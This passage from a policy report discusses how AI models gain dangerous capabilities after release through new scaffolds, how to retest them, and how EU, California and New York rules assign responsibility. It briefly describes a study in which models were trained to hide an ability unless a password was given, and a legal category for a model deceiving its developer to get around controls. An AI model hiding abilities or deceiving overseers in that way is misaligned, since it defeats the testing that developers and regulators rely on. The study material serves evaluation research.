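Real attackers can spend far more than $36. Wei and colleagues chose a small budget to show how little money is needed to improve performance, and they plotted performance against cost so that readers could see the gains at other budgets. They also recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has. A developer could budget thousands of dollars if it is worried about criminal groups, and much more if it is worried about states.

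They also barred the attacker from getting help from people, websites or stronger models. This makes it clearer how much of the danger comes from the model itself, which helps when deciding who is to blame. But a real attacker would use outside help, so a safety test needs a second figure that includes it.

No testing budget can fully cover methods that don't exist yet. Letting the model redesign its scaffold may produce a few new methods, much as an automated search produced StarHarness, but the search covers only the kinds of change that testers allow. For example, testers who had thought only of new prompts would have missed the gain from preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests, however much they spent.

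### Rules for a fair elicitation test

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* set out a checklist for the parts of the assessment beyond the attacker's budget. Testers should establish a baseline, run a small pilot, fix serious failures in the scaffold, and try prompting methods and tools that might help. They should record failed methods as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

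Under the protocol, testers should also consider who the attacker might be. A person with little technical skill may be able to copy a prompt but not build a system of several agents, while an expert may also know how to spot a wrong answer. AISI thinks elicitation experiments could serve as low-effort forecasts, because what is hard to get from today's model may be easy to get from a future one. This is promising for predicting what new models can do, but less useful to a developer estimating how much further today's model could go.

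When a tester tries many scaffolds, one of them may score well by luck. For example, if the tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 30 questions and reports the best score, that score will probably be too high.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping three separate sets of questions. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Testers first explore with perhaps two to five questions. They then use 70 to 80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and look at the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. These percentages are a starting point, since a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. The guidance calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

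An inflated score may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, while a weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look safe. Keeping separate questions for testing helps only with the first problem.

### How many retests would it take?

Testing every released model with every new technique takes a lot of work. A developer with eight released models, three risk domains and four new scaffolds a year would need 96 test runs a year (8 × 3 × 4). Testing only its two most capable models with the strongest scaffold would reduce that to six (2 × 3 × 1).

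The shortcut depends on the developer already knowing which scaffold is strongest. To find out, the developer could test all four on one model in all three domains (12 runs), then test the second model with the best scaffold for each domain (three runs), for a total of 15. This could still pick the wrong scaffold for the second model, because a scaffold's effect can vary by model. Naptime, for example, raised some models' scores and lowered another's.

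The developer should also repeat the original test before trying anything new. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded form, for example after compressing its weights to save money. If the degradation lowered the score by 10 points and a new scaffold raised it by 10, the retest would seem to show no gain. Repeating the old test on both models in each domain would add six runs, bringing the total to 21, less than a quarter of the original 96.

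Retesting only works if the first testers kept good records. Under the guidance, testers should record the exact model version, provider, code and settings, and keep full logs. Without these records, a later team can't tell whether a better score came from the scaffold or from some other change. The team also has to stop the agent from finding answers online, a risk that grows as people publish solutions.

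Cost, the usual objection to retesting, is a weak one for hacking tests. In AISI's tests, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a set of 50 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $5,000 per run, or $105,000 for 21 runs and $480,000 for all 96. Staff time would add to this, and biology tests could cost much more if experts had to grade the answers or work in a laboratory. The guidance leaves open whether cheaper, smaller versions of a test count as good practice.

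The two most capable models may also be the wrong ones to retest, since older models sometimes have weaker safeguards. A developer could start with the models closest to a capability threshold that requires safeguards they lack.

### When should a developer test again?

A developer also has to decide what should prompt a retest:

| Trigger | Example of a rule | Likely delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
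| Calendar | Retest every six months | Up to six months | A large gain soon after a test |
| Published jump | Retest when a public scaffold adds 10 points on a relevant benchmark | The time needed to notice and test it | Private tools and a series of small gains |
| Incident | Retest after serious misuse | Until somebody detects the misuse | Misuse that nobody detects |

A fixed retesting schedule is the easiest rule to check from outside, because anybody can see whether the developer published a new result on time. Its weakness is that a new technique may appear long before the next test. Testing more often is the quickest way to shorten that delay, but Anthropic found that it can make the tests less thorough. A developer could reduce this problem by retesting only the few models at the top of its list.

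A rule based on published jumps reacts faster when the technique is public, but it would miss private systems like XBOW's platform until their owners described them. A developer could watch for large differences between scaffolds on leaderboards like the one Gundlach and colleagues used. But five scaffolds that each added 4 points would together add 20 without triggering a 10-point rule, so the developer should count the total gain since the last full test.

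This rule could cause many pointless tests, since a scaffold that solves puzzles with coloured grids may be useless for hacking. A quick trial on a few dangerous tasks would usually show whether the scaffold helps with them before the developer pays for a full run.

Incidents give the strongest evidence that a technique works in practice, but they come too late to prevent the first harm, as with the GTG-1002 attacks. They are still worth including as triggers for a retest because they can reveal private scaffolds that no benchmark has measured. It is probably most sensible to set a fixed deadline for retesting and bring it forward after a large jump or an incident.

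### Once the weights are public

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw their copies or add filters to them, so it has few options if a retest finds dangerous capabilities. It can still warn companies that host the model, tell defenders what to prepare for, and be more careful with the next release.

Lifland and colleagues wrote that any assessment of publishing a model's weights, or of the model's theft, should take later techniques into account. The margin then has to last as long as the model is useful to an attacker, not just until the next test. Three years of gains would multiply to 27 at a factor of 3 a year, and to 1,000 at a factor of 10. The larger figure is probably too high, given the limits on what a fixed model can do, but even 27 is well above Anthropic's original factor of six.

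Publishing a model's weights makes retesting easier for outsiders, who can remove refusals, fine-tune the model and share what they find. That may reveal a danger sooner, but attackers can use the same access. For an open model, the bounded-budget test is therefore most valuable before release, with fine-tuning included and a generous allowance for future methods.

### Retests that found no gain

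METR's February 2026 comparison, which found no significant gain from Claude Code or Codex, also retested released models. GPT-5 had been out for about six months and Claude Opus 4.5 for about three. Earlier tests had produced similar results, and METR followed them up with newer versions of both products and a new set of tasks.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's standard measurements miss much of the recent progress, because real users benefited from new harnesses as well as new models. A reply from METR's side pointed out that METR had tested Claude Code, Codex and earlier scaffolds, but accepted that its results have wide margins of error. With margins that wide, a modest gain from a new harness could easily go unnoticed.

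A retest can also miss a gain because the testers chose the wrong technique. Testers can check for this with the method in *The Elicitation Game*, which trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out by other means. Because the ability was known to be there, the results showed which techniques worked. An ability hidden by training may be easier or harder to find than one that needs a better scaffold, so success on this test wouldn't guarantee a good retest. But if a team can't find an ability that was deliberately hidden, its failure to find gains in a released model is only weak evidence that there are none.

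## Who answers for a capability found after release?

Retests cost money, and a bad result may force a developer to restrict a product that its customers rely on. It therefore matters whose job it is to deal with later gains. "Answering for" a model can mean three different things:

- Foreseeing: before release, the developer leaves room for gains that will probably come later.
- Looking: after release, somebody checks whether those gains have arrived.
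- Acting: once people know about a dangerous capability, somebody limits the harm it can do.

Suppose a company releases a model in January that scores 28% on a set of hacking tasks, where 50% is the dangerous level. In September a university group publishes a free scaffold that raises the same model's score to 53%. If the company left no room for later gains, it failed to foresee the problem. If it never checks what new scaffolds can do, it fails to look for the problem. If the university group emails the company the result and the company carries on as before, it fails to act, even if nobody could have predicted the scaffold in January.

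A law can impose any of these duties without the others. The European Union has rules on all three, at least for companies that follow a voluntary code. California and New York require much less.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyber attacks, and report serious incidents.

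According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers must keep assessing a model's risks throughout its lifecycle, which starts with its main training and continues while people use it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

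Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Those that don't sign the Code must show compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on systemic risk.

Companies that sign must define measurable levels of capability and leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment," under-elicitation, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. So in January, the company in the example would have to consider how far its 28% might rise with better scaffolds and corrected testing mistakes, and explain why the remaining gap to 50% was enough.

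The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". If the company chose a 20-point margin on good evidence, the 25-point gain in September would exceed it without showing that the company had broken the Code. The company must describe its margins to the Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. It has to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may be unable to check the figure.

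A developer may also make promises to regulators that don't appear in its best-known safety policy. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a margin, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company has published a separate framework for its legal duties.

After release, companies that follow the Code must gather information about what their models can do. Suggested methods include watching public forums and software repositories, running leaderboards and supporting outside research. Companies must also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain time or when users get more inference computation, but they don't have to test their models with every new scaffold.

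A company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. This access would ease one of the main obstacles to outside retesting. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

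If a company has reasonable grounds to think something has seriously weakened its case for accepting a risk, it must update its report. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more inference computation and changes in how people build the model into larger systems. A new scaffold fits these examples well, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the company decides the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

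Such an update has no fixed deadline and is due within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company learns of the problem. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. In the example, those updates would fall in July and the following January, so the next one would come four months after the scaffold. If a newer model had surpassed this one in capability by then, the company might not have to make a scheduled update. The new scaffold would prompt an update only if somebody at the company noticed it and took it seriously.

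A company can also skip a six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed. Affordances include the tools a model can use, so this exception is harder to claim after a new scaffold than the similar one in OpenAI's own framework, which mentions only capabilities.

One scaffold can create work on several models, because companies can do less testing on a model if it is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". If the September scaffold gave the company reason to think its reference model was too dangerous, the company would have six months to find another reference or fully assess the newer model.

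### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and ask the provider to add safeguards or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the example, the Commission could therefore run the university's scaffold itself instead of relying on the company's account. But its staff would first have to notice the scaffold. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led its drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the latest developments. They recommended a unit to do this and an AI safety team of 100 people.

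The rules also give companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4. This delay covers the models most likely to have shown capability gains since release, because people have had the most time to find better techniques for them.

### Does building a scaffold make someone a provider?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version, and take on a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

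A scaffold normally involves no training, so its builder doesn't come near this limit. Fine-tuning that uses little compute doesn't either. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations, a modification would have to use more than 10^25 to exceed the limit. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute would use 3 × 10^23, about a thirty-third of the limit.

The builder of a powerful scaffold hasn't modified the model itself, though one could argue that the scaffold should still count as a modification because it greatly changes what people can do with the model and the one-third limit is only a guide. Under the guidelines, a company that builds another company's model into a product may be the provider of the resulting AI system, a role with separate duties, but the original developer remains the provider of the model. A university group that gives away its code without any commercial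 activity might have no provider duties.

The Commission chose a high limit partly because it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is doubtful because a technique that needs almost no resources can produce a very large gain. But under the rule, the original developer still has to deal with the model's risks when the scaffold's builder has no such duty.

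Scaffolds also don't count towards the limit of 10^25 calculations. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 to train, half the limit, and a new scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. The model then performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the limit, but the training total counted by law stays the same. The presumption based on computation therefore wouldn't apply, though the extra duties still could if the model's abilities matched those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designated it.

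### California and New York

The United States has no federal law on the most advanced AI models, but California and New York have passed their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its law in March 2026, and the final version is close to California's in many respects, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

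California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. In the example, the university group publishes the scaffold and the company deploys nothing, so the company wouldn't have to publish a new report. If the company built the scaffold into its own product, the case that it had modified the model would be stronger, but it could reply that the weights were the same.

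Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any "material modification" with their reasons. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that term. A company could review its framework every year without retesting any of its released models.

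The company's own framework could still create a duty to retest. If the framework promised to test released models with important new scaffolds, failing to do so could break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty. The law wouldn't impose this duty if the framework didn't include it. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

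California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most of the types of incident listed in Mayer Brown's (2025) summary involve actual harm, such as a death after somebody steals a model's weights, but one is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If a university group showed that a model could now carry out a serious attack, the developer wouldn't have to report it, because the list doesn't include such demonstrations.

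The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm involving a model and other software if the model "did not materially contribute" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer might claim this exclusion when an attacker has used a scaffold. That argument should fail if the model planned the attack and wrote the code, because the scaffold couldn't have done either alone. It would be more convincing if ordinary hacking software did the damage and the model only summarised the results.

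SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down completely, or to pay for yearly outside audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included both requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits starting in 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An auditor might have noticed that a developer was still relying on old tests, although the audits would mainly have checked whether the developer followed its own rules.

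New York's law has similar gaps. Companies that only build applications on other people's models don't count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that builds a scaffold therefore has no duties under the law unless it has also trained a very large model of its own.

New York requires developers to define in their frameworks when a change to a model is substantial enough to need new disclosures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This at least gives outsiders a definition to criticise. Developers must also disclose incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office might be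 able to use that power to clarify whether a large gain from a new scaffold counts as a modification.

The September scaffold would have these consequences for a large developer:

| Rules | Had to allow for later gains in January? | Has to look for them afterwards? | Has to act when the scaffold appears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, for a company that follows the Code | Yes, with a margin of "appropriate" size | Yes, through monitoring and lighter tests | Yes, it must update its report if the scaffold seriously weakens its case, and restrict the model if necessary |
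| California | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so, though it must report serious harm within 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so, though it must disclose serious harm within 72 hours |

None of this settles whether a victim could win damages. The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability, and New York's law doesn't let individuals sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. Victims might still be able to sue under other laws.

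### When customers already depend on the model

A duty to act is hardest to carry out when a model is in wide commercial use. In a 2023 forum discussion of Anthropic's first safety policy, a reader asked what the company would do if it discovered months after release that a model was more dangerous than it had thought. By then, businesses would have built critical systems on the model, and there might be no obvious way to reduce the danger. Anthropic had said the policy wouldn't disrupt the availability of its products.

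Someone from Anthropic answered that the company would try very hard to avoid this situation, partly because withdrawing a model "would suck". They also quoted the policy's procedure for under-elicited models, under which Anthropic would add safeguards in an emergency to keep serving existing customers.

The employee thought the situation was unlikely because Anthropic had set cautious thresholds and planned to retest every three months. Even the first models to reach the warning level probably wouldn't be seriously dangerous without better fine-tuning or scaffolds. The employee also expected filters and further training to deal with many of the risks, but had thought less about biological weapons than about models acting on their own.

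This reasonably explained how Anthropic hoped to avoid the problem, but it didn't fully answer the question. The reader had asked about a danger with no obvious remedy, while Anthropic assumed in its policy that it could find safeguards good enough to continue the service. If it couldn't, it would have to cut off its customers or leave a dangerous model running. Anthropic has since dropped the sixfold buffer and the three-monthly tests, which were two of the main reasons for thinking this situation unlikely. In the EU, the company no longer decides alone, because the Commission can ask it to recall a model.

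A developer could make withdrawal less disruptive by planning for it before release. It could warn customers that it may restrict a model at short notice, and keep a less capable model ready. A hospital that used the original model to summarise records could then switch to the weaker one, while an attacker would lose the capability that made the scaffold dangerous.

### Should the developer answer for everything?

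The Code gives the developer most of the responsibility. One argument for this is that developers can foresee the kind of gains that will come later, even when nobody can predict the particular technique. The company in the example knew in January that people regularly build better scaffolds. It also earns money from the model, and it can check a new scaffold more easily than anyone else because it has the original tests and a version of the model without refusals.

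This works well if people can use the model only through the company's interface. The company could try the scaffold soon after it came out and, if the result held up, block hacking requests while it built better safeguards.

It is hard to decide how much the company should have foreseen. Forecasts of later gains vary so widely that a company required to cover the worst plausible case might never release a useful model. A less demanding duty could still require the company to test scaffolds that already exist and to restrict a model that has just failed a test, since neither requires a forecast.

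If the company has published the weights, it is mostly responsible for the decision it made in January. The Code requires companies to consider their release strategy when they choose safeguards. But it requires them to monitor a model only until they stop making it available, even though people may keep using their copies for years. The AI Act exempts many open models from some of the paperwork, partly because they help research, but it doesn't exempt models with systemic risk.

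### Should it answer only for what it knew?

A narrower position is that the developer should answer only for what it could have known at release. Anthropic's first policy came close to this by defining a dangerous model in terms of only the techniques known at the time of testing, though it added a buffer for later ones. California's rule on transparency reports has a similar effect, because deployment triggers the duty to report.

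Blaming a developer for failing to predict a particular scaffold would be unfair, especially since any invention can look obvious afterwards. A developer penalized for every surprise might also publish less about its tests, to give critics less to use against it.

When a company offers a model through an interface, this argument excuses a mistaken forecast but not a failure to act, because the company continues to supply the model every day. By October, it knows about the scaffold, so if it continues to offer the same access, it is making a new decision with that knowledge.

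The argument is stronger for public weights, because the release was the last decision the company could make about those copies. But the company knew in January that it could never take the model back and that scaffolds would probably improve. If it allowed only for the scaffolds that existed then, it ignored that likely improvement.

### Should the scaffold's builder or the attacker answer?

An attacker who uses the scaffold to break into a hospital is clearly to blame for the attack. But courts can punish attackers only after the harm is done, and they can't reach some attackers at all. For example, the state-backed group that Anthropic blamed for the GTG-1002 attacks is unlikely to stand trial abroad.

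The university group also contributed to the danger, since the model stayed below the threshold until the group's scaffold appeared. But the group may have built the scaffold to help programmers fix software, without knowing how the model would score on hacking tests. Blame is even harder to assign if the gain comes from several small improvements by different groups.

If the model is behind an interface, the company can do much more than the group, because it can block dangerous uses of the model whichever copy of the scaffold they come from. The group can delete only its own copy, and other people will have copies by then.

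When the weights are public, the group has more responsibility because the company can no longer withdraw the model, while the group can still decide in September whether to publish. If the group knows that its scaffold is good at hacking, it should test the scaffold on widely used open models and warn defenders before releasing it. Demanding the same of everyone who publishes an ordinary programming tool would be excessive, since most of them have neither the tests nor the expertise.

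### Sharing responsibility according to control

Responsibility could instead depend on what each party can control. The Code partly reflects this approach by calling for developers to cooperate with the companies that license, modify or build on their models. The Commission also says that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified it.

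If the model is behind an interface, the developer would test the scaffold and restrict access if necessary. A company that resells the model would pass on the restrictions and report suspicious customers, and the university group would share its results before publishing. Once the weights are public, websites that host the model could stop offering it, and cloud companies could act against customers who use it for attacks, but neither step would affect copies running on people's own computers.

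When several parties share a duty, each may wait for the others to act. The rules therefore need to specify who acts first, which should normally be the developer while it controls access to the model. But a rule that based responsibility only on control would reward developers for giving up that control. A company could publish its model's weights, then claim that it is no longer responsible because it can no longer restrict the model.

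The developer should therefore leave a larger safety margin before release if it will be less able to act afterwards. Suppose better techniques normally add half a point a month to the hacking score. If the developer keeps the model behind an interface and retests it every six months, it needs to leave 3 points for ordinary gains. If it publishes the weights and expects people to use them for three years, it needs to leave 18 points. With a dangerous level of 50%, it could release a model scoring up to 47% behind an interface, but only up to 32% with published weights, before allowing for test error.

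A model that scored 28% would pass both limits, and the September scaffold would still raise its score to 53%. If the company offered the model only through an interface, it could respond by restricting the model. It couldn't do that once the weights were public, so before releasing them it would have to leave a margin for sudden jumps as well as ordinary gains, or else not release them.
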